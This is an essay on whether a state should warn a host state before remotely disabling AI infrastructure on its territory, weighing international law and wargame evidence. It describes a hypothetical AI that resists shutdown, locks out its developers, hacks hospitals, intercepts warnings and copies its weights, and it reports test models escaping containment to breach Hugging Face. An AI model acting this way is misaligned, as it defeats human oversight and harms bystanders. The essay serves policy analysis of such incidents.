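# Whether to warn a host state before disabling AI infrastructure on its territory

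## What disabling AI infrastructure abroad involves, and why warning is a dilemma

An AI system runs on computers located on some state's territory. If the system becomes dangerous, the government that most wants to stop it may be that of another state. That government then has to decide whether to warn the host state before it acts, and if so, how early and in how much detail. Governments have faced similar questions in military strikes, cyber operations and police raids on criminal servers. There is no settled practice for AI, and the earlier answers fit it poorly because someone may move or copy an AI system while the governments are still talking.

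### An example

Suppose a company in one country builds an AI system and runs it in a commercial data center in a second country. The company's engineers send the command to stop, but the system keeps running. It has locked them out by changing the credentials, and it is breaking into hospital and bank networks in a third country. The third country's security service traces the traffic to the data center. It has hidden access to the software that manages the servers there and could switch them off within minutes. The AI system takes up about a tenth of the data center. Most of the rest serves ordinary customers, including the host country's tax office. The host country and the third country are neither allies nor enemies.

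The third country is the acting state, which disables the infrastructure or plans to. The second is the host state. "Operator" covers both the company that runs the data center and the company that develops and runs the AI system in it. The developer has suffered a loss of control, meaning that the system acts outside human control and the developer cannot readily stop it. The data-center company is probably better placed, because its technicians could cut the power, though this would also shut down everyone else's computing. But the technicians live and work under the host state's law, and they would want to know why they were being asked to do it. The acting state therefore cannot use the surest way to shut the system down from inside the building without disclosing something.

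The AI system itself is the remaining party, and an awkward one, since it may be able to read the operator's email.

### The means, and what the host state would see

Disabling AI infrastructure means stopping its computation by any method. The mildest is for a provider to suspend an account. If the provider is subject to the acting state's law, this needs no help from the host state, which may learn of the suspension only when customers complain. This option is unavailable in the example because the developer has lost control of the system and the data-center company does not take orders from a foreign government.

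The acting state has a cyber operation ready, and this option needs no help either. Whether the host state notices depends on how much else the operation disrupts. If it shuts down only the tenth of the building that the AI system uses, the data-center company will see a fault and may take hours to suspect anything else. If the tax office's systems go down too, ministers will hear of the outage the same morning, but they won't know its cause. A hardware failure, a criminal attack, an action by the AI system itself and a foreign operation can look alike from the inside for quite a while.

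Cutting the network or the power is cruder. Carriers abroad could refuse the building's traffic, which would protect the hospitals and banks but leave the system running. To go further, the acting state needs the host state's utilities to cooperate or has to hack them, and either way the host state notices at once. These methods also harm bystanders more. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the infrastructure an advanced AI system depends on, roughly in order of the collateral damage from shutting it down, starting with data centers as the least damaging, then networks, then power generation.

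A physical strike needs no help, and nobody can miss it. It will also probably kill people.

All of these except the suspended account require the acting state to know where the machines are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats location as a precondition for any shutdown. According to the paper, there is no technological hurdle to controls at the data-center level, such as kill switches for chips. But at the time, secure hardware that would report a chip's location did not have even a working prototype, so a state may well know how to stop a machine before it knows where the machine is.

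Whether a state can choose to warn the host depends partly on how it plans to disable the infrastructure. If it needs the host's electricians, it has to talk to the host. It has a real choice about warning only if it can act alone, and two of the ways of acting alone, a cyber operation and a strike, are the ones a host would most easily take for an attack.

### The dilemma

A warning can tell the host state that the coming operation is not an attack on it, and can win the host's help, for instance in sending those technicians to the electrical room. It does both better the earlier and more specific it is. A message that something may happen somewhere in the country this week is too vague to reassure the host state. But a message that gives the building, the hour and the method also gives an operator, a disloyal official or the AI system what they would need to defeat the operation, by moving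 the workload (the running computing job) to another data center or copying the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model). No wording can give the host state these details without the risk that it passes them on.

The dilemma would be milder if the acting state knew how the host would respond to a warning. One host would cut the power within the hour. Another would refuse, perhaps because it did not believe the evidence. A third would be willing but slow, and dozens of people would know about the warning by the end of the day. The acting state can hardly tell these hosts apart until it has sent the warning, which it cannot take back. Silence is easier to reverse, because the acting state can still warn the host at any time before the operation. But waiting also carries a risk, since help that the host could give now may be worth little two days later.

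Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a highly capable system has escaped but has no redundancy yet and still depends on machines that people can identify. If the example falls inside that window, every hour of lead time, the interval between the notice and the disabling, uses up part of it. If the window has already closed and copies are running elsewhere, secrecy about this one building protects much less, and the acting state will need other governments' help anyway. The argument for silence is therefore strongest early on, which is also when the acting state knows least about what it is dealing with.

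### Four ways to give notice

Advance notice means telling the host state early enough for it to object, help or act itself. In the example, the operation is planned for Thursday, and the acting state's ambassador calls on Tuesday morning with an address and the evidence.

Partial notice is advance notice in which the acting state limits who is told or what they are told. It may tell only the head of government and one adviser, for example, or it may say only that a dangerous system is running somewhere near the capital and that foreign action may follow.

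Simultaneous notice reaches the host state as the servers go down, or just before, when it is too late for anyone to move the system. After-the-fact notice comes once the disabling is complete, whether ten minutes or ten days later.

Whether a warning counts as advance or simultaneous notice depends on how long it takes to move the system. An hour's warning is advance notice if moving it takes ten minutes, but effectively simultaneous if moving it takes a day. The acting state will often have to guess how long a move would take. It can also combine advance and simultaneous notice, giving one official a vague warning two days ahead and the full account when it disables the system. Or it can stay silent permanently and hope that the host state never works out what happened.

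### Why the subject has come up now

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specifics of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for all customers. The order came with little warning and caught the industry off guard, according to *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1, after Washington relaxed the controls.

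Governments abroad had seen another government turn off something their citizens used. The European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed.

The second event was a brief but real loss of control. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20 and announced this on July 21. The two companies dealt with it themselves, and Hugging Face had already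 stopped the activity on its own servers when OpenAI's team made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first notice. A government that wanted to intervene in the four days before OpenAI made the connection would have had trouble knowing whom to contact.

On July 23, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites both events, although the draft on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, before the July incident was public. The June event seems to have been a major motive for the bill. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu complained that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument and had no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world".

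That draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to use that ability once a serious incident has occurred. The draft gives the department power over companies, but no authority over buildings in other countries, and it doesn't provide for telling foreign governments. The company must notify each operator and user of the system as far as practicable, including those abroad. A foreign data-center company could therefore hear of a shutdown from its American supplier, while its own government might receive no official notice.

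The bill would do little in the example. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that it relies on the cooperation of private companies, and in the example the developer would willingly cooperate but still could not stop the system. The bill also excludes whatever happens in structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, so it might not have covered the July incident. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing for passage before the year's session ended.

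### What the response plans leave out

A few researchers have written plans for the hours after a loss of control, but the plans contain little about incidents that cross borders. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend "rapid and flexible" containment measures and better international coordination. Their main recommendations do not cover a system that runs on another state's territory.

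Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts: measures confined to a single data center, the shutdown of computing clusters and networks, and the emergency shutdown of power and production. The ranking is sensible as a measure of damage, but it ignores whose territory is damaged. The example involves one building, so it falls in the lowest class, alongside cases that a developer can settle without outside help. The middle class assumes infrastructure that the authorities "can access and control", and the acting state has no lawful control over the data center abroad. Gruetzemacher writes that widely spread systems will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", and he counts the missing discussion of international coordination among the paper's most significant limitations. He lists pre-negotiated protocols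 for cutting infrastructure links across borders after accidental failures, but does not say what they would contain.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado come closest to addressing the question of notice. They propose eight criteria for taking an incident to other governments. A few conditions, including a developer's loss of control and the theft or escape of model weights, call for doing so immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single party has all the relevant information. This is a good argument for telling other states early that a dangerous system exists, but Gomez and Machado don't address the separate question of whether to tell a state about a plan to disable such a system on its territory.

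### Why most of the evidence is by analogy

No state is publicly known to have disabled AI infrastructure in another country for safety reasons. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a state that did it secretly would have good reason not to disclose it. The closest recorded case is the June directive, which was motivated by security and affected people in many countries. In that case, however, the US government was instructing a company under US law.

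States have attacked data centers abroad in wartime. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, which Asia Times (2026) calls the first deliberate wartime targeting of commercial data centers by a country. The same article mentions that Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a Russian data center with military ties in 2024. As in the example, the data centers in the Emirates belonged to a foreign company, but Iran's aim was different. An Iranian news agency said the purpose of striking a third site, in Bahrain, was to identify such centers' role in supporting the enemy's military, Fortune (2026) reported. In October, Ukrainian drones hit several data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* says the attacks were apparently aimed at Russia's AI development,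 while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes them as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers. In neither account was Ukraine trying to stop an out-of-control AI system.

The remaining evidence comes from cyber operations, military strikes and police takedowns of criminal servers, where states have had to decide many times whom to tell and when. These analogies all have roughly the same weakness. An AI system that intercepted a warning might need very little time to act on it, whereas the people who stood to gain from a leak in those cases needed time to read a message, believe it and pack up.

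## Checking whether international law requires notice

International law has no separate rule about warning a state before disabling computers on its territory. States may not exercise power on one another's territory without permission, but there are some exceptions, and several of them depend on notice. A legal adviser to the acting state would therefore first ask whether the planned operation would break any obligation to the host state. If it wouldn't, the acting state needs no exception and owes no notice.

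A state that orders a provider at home to suspend an account usually breaks no obligation to the host, but governments disagree about remote cyber operations. *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) treats any state cyber activity that harms systems on another state's territory as a violation of sovereignty. If Thailand were the host in the example, the acting state would therefore commit a wrong as soon as the servers went down. New Zealand's updated position is more permissive. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that, in New Zealand's view, sovereignty does not bar necessary measures "with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors. If New Zealand were the host, switching off a tenth of the building might need no justification, though an outage at the tax office might be too destructive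 to qualify. Since the acting state can't count on the host sharing New Zealand's view, the adviser must also consider the exceptions.

### Consent

If a host state consents to an act that would otherwise wrong it, the act is lawful as long as it stays within the terms of that consent. The host state must consent before or during the act, because approval afterwards only gives up its right to complain. Consent therefore requires advance notice, which the acting state must give to someone who can bind the host state. *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012), a law review article on using force against armed groups abroad, recommends express consent from a head of state or an official of similar rank, so the consent of a police officer or the data center's manager would not be enough.

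Vague consent can lead to disputes later. When US troops pursued Pancho Villa into Mexico in 1916, Washington relied on an agreement with the Mexican government, but Mexico's leader, Venustiano Carranza, later disputed that the agreement existed. Consent can also cover a whole class of operations. Deeks notes that a 1984 agreement allowed Turkey to pursue Kurdish guerrillas in Iraq.

Deeks prefers consent for practical reasons as well. Two states working together usually know more about the target than either does alone, and their forces are unlikely to clash by mistake. But asking weakens the acting state's legal position if the host refuses, because the acting state can no longer say it did not know the host would object.

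### Countermeasures

If the host refuses, or the acting state doesn't dare to ask, the next possibility is a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state uses to press another to stop wronging it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only to the extent that they reflect custom, meaning what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

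The first condition is that the host state has done something wrong. *Countermeasures*, a chapter that prints the Commission's articles with its commentary and later decisions, includes Article 49, which allows a state to take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong. If the developer's home state were at fault in the example, that would not excuse violating the host's rights. A state that misjudges who was responsible may itself be held responsible for the operation.

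The host did not build the AI system and does not control it, so if the host has broken international law, it has most likely breached due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice recognized this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs holds that a state breaches it only if the state knows of the harmful activity, could reasonably act and fails to take appropriate measures, so an attack coming from its territory is not enough by itself.

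In the example, the host state knows nothing yet, so there is probably no breach and nothing to take countermeasures against. Once the ambassador has handed over the evidence, the host may be in breach if it does nothing. The acting state may therefore have no right to take countermeasures until it has warned the host.

The conference abstract *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations through rules for cloud and computing providers, such as requirements to identify customers, keep records and suspend access in defined cases. If governments came to accept this as law, a host without any such rules might be in breach before anyone warned it. For now it is a proposal, and even under the proposal the duties depend partly on knowledge of the risk.

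#### What Article 52 requires

If the host is in breach, Article 52(1)(a) requires the acting state to first call on it to stop the wrong and repair the damage. Article 52(1)(b) requires the acting state to notify the host of any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Article 52(2) allows "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" despite 52(1)(b), but it does not exempt the state from 52(1)(a). Read literally, the state must still make the initial demand in an emergency.

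According to the Commission's commentary, the demand and the notice can go out close together or even at the same time. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, concludes that states keep the right to take countermeasures during negotiations.

The Commission explains the urgency exception with an example from banking. A state that expects countermeasures may withdraw its assets from banks in the injured state so quickly that the required notice "might frustrate its own purpose". The commentary suggests that temporary stay orders and temporary asset freezes could qualify as urgent measures.

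The point about speed applies well to model weights, and in one way even better than to money. Money that leaves an account is visibly gone, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the acting state might switch off the right servers without ever learning that someone had sent a copy elsewhere the day before.

The analogy is weaker in other ways. In the banking example, the state that receives the notice also moves the assets. In the AI case, the host would receive the notice but the operator or the AI system would do the moving, quite possibly against the host's wishes. To rely on the exception, the acting state should be able to explain how the warning would get from the host to whoever would copy the weights. The data center is also on the host's territory, whereas the bank accounts are on the injured state's own. Finally, freezing an account is easy to undo. Pausing the workload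 and leaving the disks intact is fairly similar, but erasing the weights is not. Dias reads Article 49 as requiring a state that has several effective measures available to choose one with reversible effects, if there is one. The Commission's reasoning probably covers a short suspension of the AI system, but it is much harder to extend to destroying the model.

#### Whether the demand can be a formality

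Under the exception, the acting state must still make the demand, so it matters how much the demand has to reveal. Dias finds that it needs no special form and has no strict time limit. A general public condemnation might be enough, or an earlier protest about the same continuing wrong. An earlier draft of Article 52 suggests that in urgent cases a state could act immediately after making the demand. The acting state could then complain that a system on the host's territory was attacking its hospitals, and shut down the servers an hour later. It would not have to mention its hidden access to them.

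This would satisfy Article 52, but the host must also have committed a wrong, and a host that learned of the attacks an hour ago has hardly failed to take reasonable measures against them. James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the articles in its last years, justified requiring a demand on similar grounds. He argued that a state may not know it is breaking the law, and that without a demand it may have no chance to stop. So countermeasures are a poor basis for a surprise operation against a host that did not know about the attacks, whatever the urgency exception allows.

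Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force, which rules out a physical strike. They must end once the host complies with its obligations. If the technicians cut the power an hour after the demand, for example, the acting state can no longer use a countermeasure to switch the system off.

The victim may want a more capable ally to carry out the operation, which raises a further legal problem. In *States’ Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue counts eleven states that had taken a position on countermeasures by states that are not themselves injured. Only six clearly supported some form of them. Dias thinks the victim's request alone doesn't give an ally its own right to take countermeasures, though the ally may assist the victim within limits. It would be safer for the victim to make the demand in its own name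 and stay in charge of the operation.

### What governments say about notice

Whether customary international law requires everything in Article 52 is disputed, and most of the recent evidence comes from governments' statements on cyber operations. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Government of Republic of Korea Announces its Position* (2025), counted 32 countries that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by June 2025. None of the positions compared here deals with a foreign shutdown of an AI system, so each applies only by analogy.

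The United Kingdom does not accept that it must always notify a hostile state before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because international law should not force it to "expose highly sensitive capabilities". Under the UK's position, the secrecy must still be necessary and proportionate. CCDCOE's *Talk:Countermeasures*, a discussion page in the online toolkit of a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, quotes the 2018 speech in which the Attorney General set out this view. The UK worries that notice would reveal its methods, whereas the Commission worries that it would let the target escape. Both concerns apply in the example, since the acting state would also like to keep its hidden access to the data center's software. But the British speech was about a hostile state, and the host in the example has attacked nobody.

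Dias separates the demand from the notice, which many discussions treat as one. By her count, at least five states (the US, the UK, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica) think that even the demand may be unnecessary in exceptional, urgent cases. Israel, France, the Netherlands and several Nordic countries explicitly relax only the notice, and their view of the demand is less clear. Dias cites the Czech Republic's 2024 paper for the stricter view that the demand applies in cyberspace as it does elsewhere. Austria accepted both duties that same year but added that the notice may not apply to urgent countermeasures, according to the text on CCDCOE's toolkit. Canada wants state practice to further define the scope of notification, according to its 2022 statement on CCDCOE's site.

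Newer national positions haven't settled whether notice is required. Thailand wrote in July 2025 that countermeasures must "in principle" follow prior notification and an opportunity for the responsible state to stop. "In principle" leaves room for exceptions, but Thailand also calls countermeasures a last resort. *Colombia’s National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) states no duty of notice in its passage on countermeasures. It encourages the affected state to try direct dialogue first, if appropriate with a third state as go-between, which could help an acting state that has no good channel to the host. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says that the taboo on cyber warfare "has been openly broken" and warns that AI lowers the threshold for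 conflict between countries. Beijing would probably regard an unannounced operation on a Chinese server as part of that trend.

Dias concludes that the demand is still a condition of countermeasures, but that it is unclear whether the notice requirement in Article 52(1)(b) fully reflects customary law. The historical record supports her on the demand. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, an earlier rapporteur of the Commission, found in 1992 that states had nearly always called on the other side to comply before taking countermeasures, even in urgent cases. He attributed the exceptions partly to open disputes in which the two sides had already exchanged accusations. Dias would let a state omit notice, whether or not the case is urgent, if giving it would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and the two sides could still settle the dispute peacefully. This reading is sensible and would help an acting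 state that fears a leak, but it is her own proposal, and a host state could cite the text of Article 52 against it.

### Necessity

The plea of necessity does not require the host to have done anything wrong, so it suits the example better. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it violates. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, among others, accepts that the plea applies in cyberspace.

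Article 25 doesn't mention notice, but its "only way" requirement makes notice relevant. The Commission's commentary excludes the plea where other lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient, and it counts cooperation with other states among those means. If a phone call to the host would have got the power cut in time, switching off the servers in secret was not the only way. The acting state would need to show why it did not call. The reason might be evidence that the AI system was reading the host government's mail, or that the hospitals had only minutes left. A general distrust of foreign officials would hardly be enough.

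The condition about the host's interests also favors asking the host. The host could probably tolerate a day without its tax office, but the plea could fail if its ambulance dispatch runs on the same servers. The acting state may not know what else runs in the building, and the host can find out much more easily.

A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency, for instance by commissioning the AI system. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to pay for the damage. Necessity also can't excuse breaking a peremptory rule, one from which no state may depart. Dias counts the prohibition on force among these rules, so neither necessity nor the law of countermeasures can justify a missile strike.

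### Self-defense and the "unwilling or unable" test

Without authorization from the UN Security Council, a state may use force on another state's territory only with that state's consent or in self-defense. Self-defense requires an armed attack, and breaking into hospital and bank networks may not be one. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that disrupting essential state functions without physical destruction, injury or loss of life is not by itself an armed attack. If patients died because equipment failed, the effects might be serious enough. But Thailand also requires reasonable certainty that the attack is attributable to a state, and the AI system in the example is not acting on anyone's behalf.

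Some governments and scholars do accept self-defense against armed groups that no state directs. On this view, a victim state may use force on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat itself. Deeks set out to give the phrase some content by looking at how states had defended such operations over two centuries. She proposes that the victim state should:

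- prefer the host's consent or cooperation;
- consider the nature of the threat;
- ask the host to deal with it and allow time for a response;
- assess the host's control and capacity reasonably;
- weigh the means the host proposes to use;
- take account of past dealings with the host.

Asking the host to act first is close to being a rule. Deeks writes that virtually every state that publicly defended an operation of this kind said it had done this. In the Second World War, for example, before British forces boarded the German ship *Altmark*, Britain invited neutral Norway to bring it into Bergen and investigate whether it was carrying British prisoners. Deeks gives several reasons for the practice. The host may not know about the threat, the request is a chance to share information, and the victim state can learn something from the answer about the host's will and capacity to act. The acting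 state in the example cannot judge that will and capacity beforehand.

The host may want to see the evidence. Deeks accepts that the victim state may withhold some to protect its intelligence sources, but expects it to face strong challenges later unless it can prove its case from less sensitive material. How long the host gets to respond depends on how imminent the threat is. Deeks excuses the victim state from asking if it is highly confident that a request would be futile or would harm its security, especially if it has very strong reasons to believe that the host is colluding with the group and would tip off its members. Her example of this concern is the 2011 US raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan. An attack already under way may also leave no time to ask. But she keeps the exception narrow, noting that the US asked even the Taliban to expel al-Qaeda and that a host that expects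 foreign force may reconsider its support for the group. In the AI case, the request could leak even if the host isn't colluding with anyone, because the AI system may be able to intercept it. That fits Deeks's reason for the exception, that the request itself could do harm, better than it fits her usual example of a colluding government.

In a December 2011 post on Opinio Juris, *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, Kevin Jon Heller objects that the test isn't law. He argues that Deeks takes it from the law of neutrality, which governs wars between states and predates the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice has required that an armed group's attack be attributable to a state. Heller considers Deeks's examples too few and says that she ignores cases in which other states or the Security Council condemned such operations, including Israel's 1985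 raid on the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunis. He also quotes a footnote in which Deeks concedes that she found no case of states clearly following the test out of a sense of legal obligation, which makes it hard to call the test customary law.

Heller's criticism is convincing as an account of the law at the time, though he agrees that custom was slowly moving away from the Court's standard and that Deeks's factors have much to recommend them as a proposal. Deeks admits that the factors favor states with the power to intervene, since she took them largely from what those states said. Because of this disagreement, asking the host and getting a refusal may not make a strike lawful. If Heller is right, the request is good diplomacy but doesn't affect whether the strike is lawful. States acting in self-defense must also report to the UN Security Council immediately, but they do so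 after acting, so the report doesn't warn the host.

### Warning civilians in armed conflict

If the two states are already at war, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also applies. It requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". The warning is for the people in danger, which in the AI case would mean the technicians, the neighbors and perhaps the patients of a hospital that depends on the data center. The attacker need not notify the host government separately, though the government will hear of any public warning. States generally read the exception to cover attacks that depend on surprise. If the AI system could be moved within a few hours, an attacker would probably rely on this exception, but it would still have to take other precautions, such as striking when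 few people are in the building.

It is unclear whether switching off servers counts as an attack, which the Protocol defines as an act of violence. Colombia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts cyber operations that cause a loss of functionality as attacks, even without physical damage, but acknowledges that opinions are divided. Article 57 does not apply outside armed conflict, so it does not directly apply to the example.

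### Which basis fits the example

In the example, the host state doesn't know about the AI system and has probably done nothing wrong, so its consent is the best legal basis for the operation. Getting consent means telling a senior official about the operation early enough for the government to agree before Thursday, when it is scheduled, and in enough detail for the government to know what it is agreeing to.

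Suppose the ambassador speaks to the host government on Tuesday, and it either refuses to act or has the evidence and technicians it needs but does nothing by Wednesday night. The acting state can then argue that the host is knowingly letting its territory be used against the hospitals. Tuesday's conversation also serves as the demand under Article 52(1)(a), provided that the ambassador asked the host to stop the attacks. The urgency exception could excuse the acting state from announcing the countermeasure. The host would then be warned about the problem but may not be told when or how the acting state will disable the infrastructure.

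Complete silence until Thursday is the hardest option to justify. The most likely legal basis is necessity, but the acting state would have to show that the danger was imminent and that asking the host state first would have defeated the operation or taken too long. If it cannot show this, it would have to rely on a narrow view of sovereignty like New Zealand's. Self-defense would matter mainly for a physical strike, and even then it is a doubtful basis because no state is behind the attack.

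A treaty between the two states could change these requirements. EU members, for example, have agreed to notify one another of some cross-border wiretaps. Without a treaty, none of these legal bases requires the acting state to tell the operator anything, and only consent might require it to explain its method. But a host can't stop an attack it can't find, so a demand that gives it a real chance to comply will usually have to identify the data center.

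## Estimating what silence would cost

The law leaves the acting state some room to stay silent, so that state also has to weigh the value of a warning. Without one, the host may misread the operation as an attack, and the acting state may go without help that only the host can give or never learn that it has made a mistake. A phone call as the servers go down can still prevent a misreading, but by then it is too late for the host to disable them itself or point out an error.

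### Misreading

In the example, the host's officials would have to guess who had caused the outage at the tax office, why, and whether other buildings were next. If they take it for a hardware fault, technicians will restart the servers, including the ones that run the AI system, which could undo the operation. If they find signs of an intruder, they may blame a neighbor that has hacked them before. Even if they identify the acting state, they may take the shutdown for the first step of something larger.

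*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes the exercise closest to this situation. Starting in spring 2025, the researchers ran a two-hour scenario with four groups totaling 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which would have been hard to combine with preempting Chinese moves. They also leaned toward more aggressive responses because they didn't know whether more attacks would follow.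 In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack.

The host in the example would face a similar choice with far less at stake, since nobody has died. The players thought that isolating possibly compromised data centers made sense whoever the attacker was. A host that did this could unintentionally help the acting state, or could lock it out halfway through the operation.

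People who don't know who attacked them often do very little at first. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, ran three games for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts played the US cabinet after a cyberattack on American soil:

| Suspected attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence about the attacker |
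|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | power grid | a few, indirectly | very low |
| China | Chicago water plant | some, with thousands poisoned | low |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | thousands | high |

Doubt about who the attacker was held the players back in the Russia and China games. In the Iran game, they immediately wanted military strikes. The number of deaths and confidence about the attacker's identity rose together, so the games can't show which mattered more. Harding and her colleagues want to run further games to separate their effects.

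*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a survey of 2,025 Americans, also found that support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, though it also depended on who the suspect was. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, which paired a cyberattack that intelligence sources were 70 percent certain came from China with one that they were 40 percent certain came from the United Kingdom. Respondents chose whether to retaliate, and against whom.

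Silence may therefore gain the acting state some time, which is a real argument for it. But the host will hold back only while it is unsure who was responsible, and it may end up blaming the wrong country. The acting state also can't count on a small outage to keep the host's public calm. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), another survey experiment, found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack.

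*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026) comes closer to the case where the host is fairly sure who did it and the acting state still says nothing. The researchers gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a short account of an attack in Somalia, with four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians as casualties. The attacker was the Iranian army, an Iranian-sponsored insurgent group, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either armed or cyber. Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7 percent chose a response that the researchers classed as escalation, compared with 5.0 percent of those who read about an armed attack.

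That comparison exaggerates the difference, as Sukin and Hedgecock partly acknowledge. Every cadet chose from the same eight responses, so those who read about an armed attack had fewer ways to escalate. Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 percent escalated, but 43 percent would have done so by choosing at random. The cadets' escalation was also fairly mild. Those who read about a cyberattack were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose the most severe option, a physical attack on a state, than those who read about an armed attack. Still, about a third of those who read about a cyberattack wanted some kind of physical attack in return.

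War is still not a likely result of one unexplained shutdown. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) gives the optimists' main argument, that no cyberattack had yet warranted an armed response, and the pessimists' reply, that states were coming closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime. In the example, the more likely consequences are smaller: a retaliatory hack, a quarrel with the wrong neighbor, or a restarted AI system.

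### Lost help

An outsider with hidden access can switch servers off but can't easily keep them off without the host's help. The host's police can secure the building, its utility can cut the power, and its carriers can drop the network links. A judge can order the data-center company to leave the machines off and hand over its records, which may show where the AI system has sent copies of itself.

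Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment, which halts the incident but may leave the system intact, and threat neutralization, which ends the system's capacity to operate freely. A remote shutdown probably achieves only containment. Someone has to inspect the disks on site to be sure that nothing can restart the system, and nobody can do that without the host's permission.

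The host's help is worth most while the system is still in one place. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centers, and much harder to shut down one that has spread to personal computers. If a remote operation fails and the system spreads, a state acting alone has only crude options left. In a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States could in theory respond by itself, at short notice and worldwide, to a rogue AI system that had already spread across the globe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI built to fight it. The diplomatic awkwardness of warning the host is minor compared with any of these.

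The acting state may also overestimate how much it can do without help. In the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, the players didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk or how best to take it offline, even when the systems were on American soil. They expected to depend on the network owners for information. A foreign government would know less, unless its intelligence service had studied the target building for a long time.

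Some hosts could give little help even if they wanted to. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency then coordinate containment. A host with such an agency could act on a warning quickly, while a host without one might spend the first day working out which ministry was responsible. The acting state should therefore estimate what this host's help would add to its own efforts in the time available, which may not be much.

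### Lost correction

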